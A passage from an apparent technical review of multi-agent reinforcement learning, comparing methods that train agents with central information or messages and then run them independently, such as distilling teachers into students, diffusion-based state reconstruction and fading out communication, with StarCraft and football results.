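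That improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. If a robot can get permanently stuck under a shelf, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the loss can again grow with the square of the episode length. Further rounds also cannot close an information gap, as Lin and colleagues point out. In the hidden-coin game, half of agent 2's calls would still be wrong no matter how many the teacher labelled.

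In practice, decentralising the controller sometimes lost almost no performance. Lin and colleagues tested a StarCraft battle in which three Stalkers and five Zealots fight an identical team controlled by the strongest built-in AI that does not cheat. They trained central controllers for 2 million steps, picked the best one and decentralised it. Over five runs, the decentralised agents matched the controller's high win rates, sometimes reaching 100%, while independent Q-learning performed poorly.

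Copying also required little extra training. In a navigation task, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding and cannot observe one another's velocity. Lin and colleagues trained controllers to a score of −350 in about 50,000 episodes and needed about 7,000 more to bring the students above −355. MADDPG, an earlier method with local actors and central critics, took from 80,000 to more than 100,000 episodes to reach the same level.

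In another navigation task, with six agents, the students did better than their teacher. To save computation, Lin and colleagues kept the number of joint actions small by training a controller that could move only one agent at a time. Because its students copied it inexactly, they learned to move simultaneously and earned a higher reward.

### Whose experience to train on

DAgger needs extra simulator time because the students have to act. Chen (2019), in *A New Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by reusing experience from the teacher's own training. The teacher is a set of global policies built on one shared network, which reads the full state and feeds a separate output for each agent. Training also adjusts how much random variation each agent adds to its actions, so that the team explores together. After this training, each local policy learns from the stored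 states to minimise the squared distance between its action and the global policy's action.

Chen replayed those states from oldest to newest, so the students finished training on states close to those the final policies produce. Chen found that this worked better than drawing states at random. The early data may also protect against compounding errors, because a half-trained team's mistakes lead it into many states that a fully trained team avoids, and the fully trained teacher labels all of them.

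On four tasks with three agents each, Chen's local policies kept pace with the global ones up to a point and then stopped improving. They still learned faster than MADDPG. On a navigation task, they reached a score of −390 after about 150,000 episodes, and MADDPG needed twice as many. Both in training and in use, each local policy sends its teammates a message of one or three numbers at every step.

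In *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Jin and Tang (2022) had non-communicating students act while the teacher was still learning. Their method, IGM-DA, starts from the criticism that errors accumulate in QMIX and related methods. The training targets in these methods include the value of the next step, so if an agent's local network lacks the information to represent that value correctly, the error enters the target for the previous step, then the one before that, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant error $e$ at every step, the total error can reach $100e$.

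In IGM-DA, the teacher's networks take in the global state and learn by value decomposition, as in QMIX. The students' local networks only copy the result and are not used to estimate the values. This keeps the value estimates cleaner, but every wrong action the students take still hurts their performance.

In DAgger, the students gather all the data, so the teacher trains in the situations they create. Under plain behaviour cloning, the teacher learns from its own play and may never adapt to teammates who see less. Hong and colleagues found that DAgger performed far better than behaviour cloning on MMM2, a StarCraft battle between mixed teams of ten and twelve units.

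The main tests of IGM-DA used a sight range of zero, so each unit knew only its own condition and available actions. Averaged over six battles, IGM-DA raised QMIX's win rate from 47.8% to 68.9%. The largest gain was from 1.9% to 43.9%, in the battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots. At the normal sight range of 9, gains were no longer assured, because the students could already see almost everything and the teacher had little to add. In the same Stalker battle, the extra training burden made the result worse.

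*CTDS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) also trained teacher and students together, but let the teacher gather the data. The teacher's agents have unlimited sight, while in StarCraft the students see only units within a distance of 2. The students send no messages. The paper applied the method to QMIX, to VDN (which adds up the local scores) and to QPLEX (a later relative of QMIX that can represent more kinds of payoff). The table gives average win rates over five battles. The last column is the retention ratio, the student's win rate divided by its teacher's.

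| Base method | Trained without a teacher | Teacher | Student | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 10.4% | 35.1% | 25.9% | 74% |
| QMIX | 25.4% | 59.6% | 42.1% | 71% |
| QPLEX | 21.8% | 48.7% | 39.0% | 80% |

Results in individual scenarios varied widely around the averages. With QMIX, the students kept 98% of the teacher's win rate when two Colossi faced 64 Zerglings, but only 35% on MMM2, where the teacher won 80.6% of battles and the students 28.1%. IGM-DA's students won 55.4% on MMM2 with no sight at all. This higher win rate is only weak evidence that students should gather the data, because ordinary QMIX also did somewhat better in Hong and colleagues' experiment than in Zhao and colleagues'.

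### What the student should copy

The two methods also copy different things. An IGM-DA student learns how often the teacher would choose each action, given what the student has observed, and then takes the most frequent one. A CTDS student learns the teacher's value for every action, by minimising

$$L = \sum_{i} \sum_{a} \big(\hat{Q}_i(\hat{h}_i, a) - Q_i(h_i, a)\big)^2,$$

where the hats mark the teacher's values and its fuller history. Zhao and colleagues prove that this leads the student towards the teacher's average value over the information that the student lacks.

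The difference can change the decision. Suppose a unit must attack or hold its position, and the teacher can see whether an ambush waits out of the unit's sight. There is no ambush 60% of the time, and attacking is then worth 10 and holding 8. With an ambush, attacking is worth −20 and holding 5. The teacher attacks in the first case and holds in the second, so three students that copy different targets behave as follows:

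- A student that copies the most frequent action always attacks, for an average of −2.
- A student that copies the teacher's action distribution and samples from it attacks 60% of the time, for an average of about 1.5.
- A student that copies the action values learns an average of −2 for attacking and 6.8 for holding, so it always holds and earns 6.8.

The student can learn from the chosen action only which option ranked first, but from the values it can also learn by how much. It can then learn that attacking is slightly better in one case and disastrous in the other.

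A softened action distribution lies between the two. The teacher turns its score $z_a$ for each action into a probability,

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/\tau}},$$

and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the probability spreads. If the scores are the action values above, a student trained at a temperature of 1 gives holding a probability of 47% and still prefers to attack. At a temperature of 10 it gives holding 64%. Softening passes on some of the information about the size of the differences, and it also works for teachers that have a policy but no action values.

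Action values also have weaknesses. The teacher's values are calculated as if the team will keep acting with full information from the next step, so they are too optimistic for students and leave out the benefit of scouting. The local scores in QMIX are not amounts of team reward, and because the mixing weights depend on the state, averaging the scores over hidden states may weight some too heavily.

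All these targets treat each agent separately. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Distillation* (Tseng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds a target that covers relations between agents. It uses offline data, meaning recordings of earlier play, with no further access to the environment. The teacher is a transformer, a network for sequences, that reads every agent's observations, actions and rewards and predicts the team's next actions. Each student is a transformer that reads only its own agent's record and does not communicate with other agents.

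Inside the teacher, a list of numbers called a feature vector summarises each agent's situation. Writing $\hat{f}_i$ for the teacher's vector and $f_i$ for the student's, the relational loss is

$$L_i^{rel} = \sum_{j \neq i} H\big(\angle(\hat{f}_i, \hat{f}_j),\ \angle(f_i, f_j)\big),$$

where $\angle$ is the angle between two vectors and $H$ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones. If the teacher represents two marines in similar positions by nearly parallel vectors, the students should too. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every angle unchanged, so the students can use different features from the teacher as long as the pattern among agents survives.

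The angles alone don't determine which action to take, so Tseng and colleagues combined the relational loss with two others, one for predicting the recorded actions and one for matching the teacher's action distribution. The relational loss also can't coordinate the students' random choices during execution, because each student still computes its features from its own history.

The gains varied by task. In simulated motorway traffic, the full method scored 23.35, compared with 18.33 for a version with conventional distillation and 18.78 for the best competing method. With poor-quality motorway data, it scored slightly lower than the best competing method. In four StarCraft battles, its lead over the best competing method ranged from almost nothing (18.12 against 18.09) to about 11% (18.78 against 16.91).

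### Smaller students

Distillation began as a way to compress large networks, and *KD-MARL* (Pavel, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both compression and decentralisation. Their teacher is a MAPPO team with about 110,000 parameters whose agents observe everything. The students have about 4,000 parameters and receive only some kinds of information. When five marines fight six, for example, two of the five receive data only on enemies and another receives data only on allies.

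The students learn from a fixed dataset of the teacher's play. Their loss combines the teacher's softened action distribution, the similarity between agents' features and a division of the team into roles. It also includes a cross-entropy term, but in the training algorithm this differs from the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's action distributions only by the teacher's entropy. The student can't change that entropy, so the two terms push the student in the same direction. The teacher's critic estimates how much better or worse than expected each recorded action turned out, and the students learn to make the better actions more likely without training their own critic.

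With eight marines on each side, the teacher won 89.91% of battles and the students won 88.97%. With Stalkers and Zealots, the teacher won 68.31% and the students won 60.28%, so the students kept 88% of the teacher's win rate. The students fought these battles without communicating and needed 3.3 to 11.7 times less arithmetic per StarCraft episode than the teacher.

Students can keep most of the teacher's win rate even when the teacher helped them little, though. With five marines against six, the students won 58.66% of games, which was 95% of the teacher's win rate. But MAPPO networks with the same size and inputs reached 58.09% without a teacher, so lacking the teacher's information and capacity mattered little there. Distillation helped much more when Pavel and colleagues shrank some of the networks further. In the same battle, the distilled students then won 56.15% of games, compared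 with 44.78% for the directly trained networks.

They also compared methods on the battle of Stalkers and Zealots with restricted inputs and the smallest networks. CTDS won 46.08% of games, Tseng and colleagues' method 54.92% and KD-MARL 58.17%. PTDE, in which each agent estimates the missing global information, won 61.56% but used about 2.4 times as much computation as KD-MARL.

### When copies need messages

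Some tasks require the students to communicate. In one that Lin and colleagues tested, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal, and a listener that cannot see this must go to it. The central controller observes the goal directly and needs no messages, so the speaker has none to imitate. It learns what to send from the listener's errors. Because the listener's action depends on the message, training can backpropagate the listener's imitation loss through the message and adjust the speaker's network to reduce it. The students then solved the task, but they still need the communication channel after training.

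*CoLA* (Kashyap, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to simulated robot arms. Each arm uses a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The method leaves this network unchanged and trains a new component that chooses the arm's actions, along with a channel that carries 64 numbers from each arm to its partners. The arms learn to imitate a scripted expert that has access to the global state. Each arm chooses ten movements at a time, so the arms exchange messages once every ten control steps.

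| Method | Source of the training situations | What the students copy | Messages in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The students' own play | Chosen actions | None, except in tasks that require them |
| Chen | The teacher's training | Chosen actions | One or three numbers per agent at each step |
| IGM-DA | The students' own play | Frequency of each chosen action | None |
| CTDS | The teacher's play | All action values | None |
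| Tseng and colleagues | Existing recordings | Recorded actions, action distributions, relations between agents | None |
| KD-MARL | Recordings of the teacher | Action distributions, relations, roles | None in StarCraft |
| CoLA | Recordings of a scripted expert | Chosen actions | 64 numbers per arm, every ten steps |

Kashyap and colleagues also trained versions of CoLA with every message set to zero, which shows when copies that don't communicate are good enough. In the hardest task, one arm hands a box to another, which must put it on the tray that matches a coloured marker. The first arm can always see the marker, but the second almost never can. This is the same problem as the hidden coin, but with three possibilities instead of two.

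The arms succeeded 76.0% of the time with messages and 1.3% with zeroed messages. According to the paper, most of that difference is unrelated to the colour. The zeroed version completed the handover in only 8.0% of episodes, while a simpler baseline without any channel managed 88.7%, so training with zeroed messages had damaged the whole policy. A fairer measure is how often the arms chose the right tray once they had placed the box on one. CoLA chose correctly 85.7% of the time and the simpler baseline 26.4%, while guessing would give 33.3%.

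The other tasks only require the arms to pass an object between them, and removing messages reduces success much less. When each of two arms had only its own wrist camera, success fell from 74.8% with messages to 64.3% without. When both also had a shared overhead view of the workspace, success was 90.6% with messages and 88.3% without, a difference within the normal variation between test runs.

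## Can an agent rebuild global information from its own history?

A student that copies a teacher's actions has to work out indirectly which hidden facts those actions depended on. Reconstruction turns this into a separate task. The team first learns a policy that uses global information $z$. Another network, $g$, learns to estimate $z$ from the agent's own history, usually by minimising the reconstruction loss

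$$L_{rec} = \lVert g(h_i) - z \rVert^2.$$

The simulator supplies the true $z$ during training. After deployment, the agent computes $\hat{z}_i = g(h_i)$ and feeds it to the policy in place of $z$. For example, a warehouse robot would estimate where its teammates are and pass that estimate to a policy trained on their real positions. Agents can also reconstruct something other than the state, as in TACO, a method that gradually removes communication between agents, where each agent reconstructs its teammates' messages.

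### An estimate adds no information

Since the agent computes $\hat{z}_i$ from $h_i$, anything the estimate reveals about the state was already in the history. Formally, $I(\hat{z}_i; s \mid h_i) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information. This still holds if $g$ adds random noise, as long as the noise is independent of the state. A policy that uses the estimate is therefore still a local policy, so reconstruction cannot raise the best return that local policies can reach. In the hidden-coin game, agent 2 could only estimate "heads with probability one half".

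Any gain must come from making a good local policy easier to learn, which could happen in several ways. The reward is one number per step and is often zero, whereas the state gives the network dozens of values to predict, which can train it to remember where the agent last saw an enemy. Central information can also help a team discover a strategy that the agents can carry out without it. And if the policy's own input omits part of the history, an estimator with a longer memory can supply the missing information.

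The full summary of what an agent knows is a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state given the history. A single number per hidden fact is often a poor substitute. An agent acting alone needs only its belief to act optimally, a classical result that Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) take as their starting point in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that this isn't enough in a team, because an agent must also predict its teammates, who act on histories it cannot see. A robot might know exactly where its teammate is and that the aisle ahead of that teammate is blocked, but not whether the teammate has noticed. It is therefore safer to add a state estimate to the local history than to replace the history with it.

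### Tailoring the global state to each agent

The simplest way to use global information is to give every agent the same summary of the state. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *PTDE*, tried this with QMIX and found that it sometimes made the team worse. Much of the state is irrelevant to any one agent, and each agent has to learn to ignore a different part of it. PTDE instead produces a separate vector for each agent, in these steps:

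1. A small network takes in agent $i$'s current observation, its last action and its index, and outputs a set of weights and biases.
2. A second network uses those weights and biases to process the global state. Its output defines a Gaussian distribution, from which the method draws a vector $z_i$.
3. The agent's action values depend on $z_i$ together with a recurrent summary of its local history. QMIX's mixing network combines the chosen values, and all the networks train together on the team's reward.
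4. Once this training is over, the developers record 100 episodes. A student network learns to output $z_i$ from the agent's observation, last action and index alone, by minimising the squared error.
5. In use, the student's output replaces $z_i$, and the rest of the agent's network stays as it was.

The student network has no memory. An agent that saw an enemy two steps ago still has that fact in its recurrent summary, but the student cannot use it when estimating $z_i$.

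Chen and colleagues tested PTDE on six StarCraft battles, with three training runs for each. The table gives average win rates. Its two middle columns are for teams that still had the global state when they played.

| Battle | Plain QMIX | Same vector for all | Tailored vectors | After distillation | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots | 12.8% | 86.8% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 89% |
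| 5 marines v 6 | 58.6% | 69.6% | 80.6% | 69.0% | 86% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 and 6 | 14.0% | 2.6% | 77.6% | 67.4% | 87% |
| 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | 1.2% | 40.5% | 71.2% | 52.4% | 74% |
| 3 Stalkers v 8 Zealots | 35.5% | 33.2% | 99.0% | 57.6% | 58% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 and 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 89% |

The distilled agents use only local information, so their win rates show what local information allows. Plain QMIX, which had the same observations and a recurrent memory, won 12.8% of the battles against five Zealots, while the distilled team won 88.7%. A good local policy therefore existed, but plain QMIX failed to find it. In the last battle, plain QMIX fought the larger enemy force head-on and lost every time. The distilled team sent one fast Stalker to draw away five Zealots, killed the rest of the enemy with superior numbers and then fought the five. Central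 information probably helped the team discover this tactic, but the agents could carry it out with only local information.

The central team's win rate does not predict how much of it the independent copies keep. With tailored vectors, three Stalkers won about 99% of battles against either five or eight Zealots, but the copies kept 89% of that win rate in one case and 58% in the other.

Giving all agents the same vector lowered QMIX's win rate from 14.0% to 2.6% in one battle and by a negligible amount in another. Win rates fell similarly with other base methods, from 39.7% to 15.5% for VDN against three Stalkers and six Zealots, and from 76.7% to 60.2% for MAPPO against five Zealots. Tailored vectors did better than the shared one in every StarCraft battle where either won any games.

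In five Google Research Football scenarios, the distilled agents won between 51.7% and 81.8% of games, compared with 18.4% to 60.9% for plain QMIX. Their win rates were 81% to 110% of the central team's. The figure above 100% comes from a scenario with three attackers against two opponents, where the distilled agents won 73.2% of games and the central team won 66.4%. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

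### Does it help to wait until the teacher has finished?

In Chen and colleagues' tests, CTDS, which trains teacher and student together, retained less of its teacher's performance than PTDE did. With five marines against six, the CTDS student won 49.0% of battles and its teacher won 69.8%, a retention ratio of 70%, compared with 86% for PTDE. With six Hydralisks, the student won 20.4% and the teacher 36.7%, a ratio of 56%, compared with 74% for PTDE. The CTDS teacher never won the battle against three Stalkers and seven Zealots, so its retention ratio there is undefined.

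Chen and colleagues attribute PTDE's advantage over CTDS to its two separate stages. When a student trains alongside its teacher, the outputs it has to match keep changing, and some of the stored data it learns from came from older versions of the teacher. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the two methods also differ in what the student copies. CTDS students learn the teacher's action values, while a PTDE student learns only an input to the value network, which it inherits already trained.

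A later method returned to simultaneous training with mixed results. In *Double Distillation Network for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the teacher again gets a tailored version of the state, $\hat{S}_i = S W_i + B_i$, with weights and biases generated from agent $i$'s local information. The student is a complete agent network with the same structure, and it has three targets:

- the tailored state itself, by squared error;
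- the teacher's intermediate features, by KL divergence;
- the teacher's action values, also by KL divergence.

The method also adds a reward for novelty. One network with fixed random weights processes the global state, and another learns to predict the first network's output. The prediction is poor for states that the team has rarely visited, so adding the prediction error to the reward encourages exploration. The student doesn't need the global state for this, because only the teacher learns from the reward.

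| Battle | PTDE: central, then local | Double Distillation Network: central, then local |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots | 99.2%, 88.7% | 97.0%, 93.2% |
| 5 marines v 6 | 80.6%, 69.0% | 71.9%, 54.0% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 and 6 | 77.6%, 67.4% | 87.8%, 40.1% |

In the last of these battles, the Double Distillation Network had a stronger teacher than PTDE but a much weaker student, with a retention ratio of 46% compared with PTDE's 87%. On MMM2, its student won 60.4% of battles and its teacher won 87.9%. The training set-ups differed, so small differences between the columns mean little. For example, plain VDN, which has no teacher, won 90.9% of battles against five Zealots in *Double Distillation Network for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and 65.3% in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

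The paper gives independent support for tailoring. When the teacher received the raw state instead, its win rate on MMM2 dropped from 87.9% to 12.4%. The evidence for the novelty reward is weaker. The teacher won 78.4% of games on MMM2 without it and between 77.7% and 87.9% with it, depending on how much of the experience was set to earn the reward.

### Why squared error returns an average

Suppose a robot knows that its teammate is in either the left aisle, at $-1$, or the right aisle, at $+1$, with equal probability. If the robot's estimate is $m$, the expected squared error is

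$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m-1)^2 = m^2 + 1.$$

The expected error is smallest at $m = 0$, which puts the teammate inside the shelves between the aisles. Predicting either aisle gives an expected error of 2, twice as high. Training with squared error therefore leads the network to an estimate that matches neither possible state, and more data only brings it closer to that estimate.

The harm this does depends on how the state is encoded. If the left aisle is $(1, 0)$ and the right aisle $(0, 1)$, the average is $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, which is exactly the robot's belief. If the state is a single coordinate, the average no longer shows that there are two possibilities. Reporting the variance as well doesn't fully solve the problem, because a belief centred on the shelves and spread smoothly around them can have the same mean and variance. Gupta and colleagues point out that,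 for single agents, two beliefs can have the same mean and variance and still require different actions.

How the average affects decisions depends on the layers that receive it. In the earlier example, a unit must attack or hold while an ambush waits out of sight 40% of the time. With $z$ set to 0 without an ambush and 1 with one, the average estimate is 0.4. If the network's action values are linear in $z$, attacking is worth $10 - 30 \times 0.4 = -2$ and holding is worth $8 - 3 \times 0.4 = 6.8$. These are the correct averages, and the unit holds. But the policy trained only with $z$ at 0 or 1, so training does not ensure sensible decisions at values in between. A network that treats everything below 0.5 as safe would attack. PTDE faces this risk because it averages an input, whereas CTDS averages the action values themselves.

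### Sampling a possible state

A generative model avoids the impossible average by producing one possible state. For the robot above, an ideal model would place the teammate in the left aisle in half of its samples and in the right aisle in the other half. Most reconstruction methods that do this use diffusion models, which are best known for generating images.

Training a diffusion model starts with a true state $s$ and adds random noise $\epsilon$ at one of $K$ strengths:

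$$s^k = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_k}\, s + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_k}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_k$ shrinks as $k$ grows, so that less and less of the state remains. A network learns to predict the noise from $s^k$, $k$ and whatever the agent knows. In use, the agent starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise until it has a clean state. Different starting noise can lead to different states.

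In *Beyond Local Views*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2024) built this into a method called SIDIFF. Each agent generates a state from its own history. A second network extracts the parts useful for the agent's decision, and the agent combines these parts with its local observation. To save time, the agents train with the true state and use generated ones only when they act separately. QMIX with SIDIFF won more often than QMIX alone in nearly all the StarCraft battles in the paper.

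Reconstruction explains only part of that improvement. Xu and colleagues also tested a version that generated no state and fed the local observation into the extraction network instead. It did worse than the full method in both battles they tried, but still better than QMIX, so the extra network layers helped by themselves.

*On Diffusion Models for Multi-Agent Partial Observability* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically how an agent's diffusion model represents its uncertainty. It shows that repeated denoising by an error-free model settles on a state that fits the agent's history, and that every such state is a possible end point. In the paper's smallest example, four sensors watch four areas for one target, and each sensor covers only nearby areas. Two sensors see the target in area 1, so their models have a single end point. Another sensor sees nothing nearby, and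 its model ends up at area 1 or area 4 equally often.

Further denoising cannot show which of that sensor's end points is right. The sensors can identify the right one by comparing their end points, because area 1 is the only one they all share, but comparing requires messages. With real networks, the end points also drift away from the true states and may no longer coincide. Wang and colleagues therefore pass one estimate from agent to agent, and each agent denoises it using its own history. On new data from a SMACv2 battle, this chain had roughly half the squared error of an agent working alone.

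In the same tests, giving an agent's model ten past observations instead of one reduced its error on the training data but increased it on new data. Although a longer history can in principle contain more useful information, it also gives a network more irrelevant detail to memorise. Increasing the number of training examples from 100,000 to 500,000 cut the error on new data by almost three quarters.

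### GlobeDiff

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeDiff*, add a short code, here called $y$, that selects among the possible states. For the robot in the warehouse, the code might stand for "left aisle" or "right aisle". If $x$ is the information available to the agent, the model's probability for a state is

$$p(s \mid x) = \int p_\theta(s \mid x, y)\, p_\phi(y \mid x)\, dy.$$

During training, one network $q_\psi(y \mid x, s)$ computes a code with the true state in view. Another, $p_\phi(y \mid x)$, learns to produce plausible codes from $x$ alone, so that it can take over in use. The loss combines the usual noise prediction with a penalty on the difference between the two:

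$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(s^k, x, y, k) \big\rVert^2 + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q_\psi(y \mid x, s) \,\big\|\, p_\phi(y \mid x)\big).$$

The model first trains on existing recordings and then updates every 50 episodes as the team learns. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the true state. In use, each agent draws a code of 16 numbers, generates a state in five denoising steps and acts on that state.

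Yang and colleagues prove two limits on the error. The general one is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert^2 \leq 2 W_2^2 + 4\,\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x).$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far the model's distribution of states is from the true one, and $\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x)$ is the spread of the states that fit the agent's information. Better training can bring $W_2$ to zero but cannot change the variance. With the two aisles, the variance is 1, so even a perfect model has a bound of 4. The actual expected squared error is 2 for a sampled aisle and 1 for the impossible average. Sampling therefore increases the squared error, but it gives estimates that could be true.

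The other result applies when states fall into well-separated clusters. It guarantees that a generated state lies close to the centre of some cluster, with an error that depends on training quality and cluster width. In the warehouse, the robot would place its teammate in an aisle rather than inside the shelves, but possibly in the wrong aisle.

For the experiments, Yang and colleagues had to make StarCraft harder. Cutting the units' sight range from 9 to 3 in SMACv2 lowered MAPPO's win rate by only 0.03, so they removed enemy types and health from the observations. They also used two kinds of input. In battles from the original SMAC, $x$ is the agent's own recent observations:

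$$x_t = \{o^i_{t-3}, \dots, o^i_t\}.$$

In SMACv2, where they judged local observations too poor for this, $x$ is the current observations of all the agents:

$$x_t = \{o^1_t, \dots, o^n_t\}.$$

The agents must communicate at every step to assemble the second kind, so those results aren't examples of decentralisation without messages.

| Battle | Input to GlobeDiff | MAPPO | Enlarged MAPPO | GlobeDiff |
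|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | Own history | 27% | 1% | 49% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 and 6 | Own history | 20% | 1% | 28% |
| 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | Own history | 12% | 1% | 47% |
| Zerg, 5 v 5 | All agents' observations | 22% | 23% | 33% |
| Protoss, 5 v 5 | All agents' observations | 21% | 24% | 38% |
| Terran, 5 v 5 | All agents' observations | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Zerg, 10 v 10 | All agents' observations | 13% | 15% | 25% |
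| Zerg, 10 v 11 | All agents' observations | 6% | 7% | 12% |
| Terran, 10 v 11 | All agents' observations | 2% | 3% | 7% |

Only the first three rows are relevant to separate agents, and the gain with six Hydralisks is large. The agents used only their own observations, so the gain must come from easier learning.

Yang and colleagues included the enlarged MAPPO, with about as many parameters as GlobeDiff, to check that size alone does not explain the gains, but the check isn't convincing. The larger network hardly ever won in the first three battles, which suggests that it failed to train properly, and in the other six it lacked the teammates' observations that GlobeDiff had. A version of MAPPO that received all those observations directly is a better comparison for SMACv2. It did worse than plain MAPPO on some maps, so GlobeDiff evidently helped the agents use what they were sent.

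The method did not significantly outperform MAPPO in most battles when the diffusion model was replaced with an ordinary network that makes a single guess, or with a simpler generative model. This fits the argument against averaging, which is that a policy trained on true states is more likely to cope with a generated state that looks real than with a blend of several possible states.

Even a perfect sampler can lead to poor decisions if the agent treats one sample as the truth. The unit facing a possible ambush would generate a state without an ambush 60% of the time and attack. It would earn about 1.5 on average, no better than a student that samples from the teacher's actions. It could raise its average to 6.8 by generating many states, averaging the action values over them and choosing the best action, but each extra state requires another run of the diffusion model.

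### Estimating less than the state

Agents may not need to rebuild the whole state. Gupta and colleagues compared ways of encoding a belief on eight single-agent tasks and found that an encoding that reconstructs a belief well is not necessarily a good input for control. Training an encoder to predict something relevant to the task often helped more, but it could do harm when the prediction left out uncertainty that the agent needed in order to seek information.

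COLA (unrelated to CoLA, the method for robot arms) has the agents infer a shared label in place of the state. It treats their observations at one moment as different views of the same situation. Training pushes the agents to give the same label to the same moment, and each agent uses its label as an extra input to its policy. The labels must also vary between situations, because otherwise the agents could agree perfectly by always choosing label 1.

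A label can help the agents coordinate even if it contains little information about the state. If the three agents in the number game all infer label 1, they can play 3, 3, 4, and if they all infer label 2, they can play 4, 3, 3. But the label can only reflect what every agent can infer, so agent 2 can't learn from it how the hidden coin fell. Agents whose views barely overlap may also infer different labels and choose actions that clash.

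Xu and colleagues compared COLA with SIDIFF on StarCraft. COLA did better with three Stalkers against five Zealots, while SIDIFF was well ahead on MMM2 and in two battles where a team of marines was outnumbered by one. COLA still beat the other methods in those three battles, so a rough label captured some of the benefit.

In a newer design, *MA-JEPA* (2026), each agent acts on a state inferred from its own history during both training and deployment. The policy therefore never learns to rely on global input that an estimate must later replace. A central predictor, used only in training, takes in all the agents' inferred states and actions and predicts a compressed form of each agent's next observation. Each agent's inference network processes these predictions as it would real observations, so the team can train on predicted steps.

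## How can agents communicate in training and then stop?

A policy can also learn to depend on messages from teammates instead of the simulator's state. The simulator fixes what the state contains, but agents can learn what to send, so training can favour messages that help the team and that each agent can later do without.

### Fading from messages to estimates

TACO, the method in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, mixes real messages with local estimates and slowly shifts the balance towards the estimates. It extends QMIX as follows:

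1. Each agent's recurrent network turns its history into a feature vector $f_i$, which the agent sends to its teammates.
2. Agent $i$ gives each teammate $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$ that depends on both agents' features, a technique called attention. The weights add up to 1, and the combined message is $v_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} f_j$.
3. A small network estimates that combined message from $f_i$ alone. Its output is $\hat{v}_i$.
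4. The agent's action values depend on $f_i$ and on the mixture $\bar{v}_i = \alpha \hat{v}_i + (1 - \alpha) v_i$.

The weights come from two learned matrices, $W_q$ and $W_k$:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(f_j^\top W_k^\top W_q f_i)}{\sum_{l \neq i} \exp(f_l^\top W_k^\top W_q f_i)}.$$

The mixing share $\alpha$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 over training. Since $\bar{v}_i - v_i = \alpha(\hat{v}_i - v_i)$, the squared error that reaches the policy is $\alpha^2$ times the estimator's own squared error, or a sixteenth of it at $\alpha = 0.25$. The policy therefore receives small errors while the estimator is still poor, and the estimator's full error only after it has had time to improve.

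All the networks train together on

$$L = L_{TD} + \beta\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \lVert \hat{v}_i - v_i \rVert^2,$$

where $L_{TD}$ is QMIX's usual loss and $\beta$ is 3 or 5 in the experiments. The reconstruction term adjusts the messages as well as the estimates, so it discourages a team from relying on messages that the receiver could not have predicted. If $\beta$ is too high, the team learns to send predictable messages at the expense of winning.

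The design is based on a test on MMM2, in which a mixed team of ten units fights a mixed team of twelve. The experimenters gave QMIX agents extra information while they played. The full global state did not help, the plain average of the teammates' features helped a little, and the attention-weighted average helped a lot. The attention-weighted average was also much easier to reconstruct from local history than the other two. The paper explains this with the example of two units standing side by side, which see nearly the same things and should attack the same enemy. Each can guess the other's features well and needs those features most. The features of a unit on the far side of the battle are harder to guess and less relevant.

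The usefulness part of this test is more convincing than the reconstruction part, because mean squared error depends on the scale of the target. Halving every number in a vector cuts the squared error of predicting it by three quarters without making the vector any more predictable.

On six StarCraft battles, TACO ended training about level with a version of QMIX that kept its attention messages throughout, except in the battle of five marines against six, where TACO was ahead. On three SMACv2 battles between teams of Stalkers, it did better than the communicating version. These battles had random starting positions but fixed teams, because the experimenters thought random teams would keep the agents from developing a stable way of communicating. TACO also improved both QMIX and VDN in three football scenarios and again beat the versions that kept communicating. The paper presents these results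 as learning curves from four runs per method, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

An experiment on MMM2 tested whether the gradual change matters by holding $\alpha$ at 0 throughout training and then cutting the channel all at once. This version learned more slowly and performed worse. Its policy had never received an estimate before it had to rely on one. PTDE also switches abruptly, from tailored state vectors to estimates of them.

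### Turning attention inwards

*Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents CADP, a method that trains each agent to stop paying attention to its teammates. The agents do not estimate anything.

Each agent computes a message $m_j$ from its own observation. Agent $i$ then forms

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}\, m_j,$$

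where the attention weights $c_{ij}$ add up to 1 and, unlike in TACO, include a weight $c_{ii}$ on the agent's own message. If $c_{ii}$ reaches 1, then $z_i = m_i$, which the agent can compute without any help. The attention mechanism and the channel can then both go.

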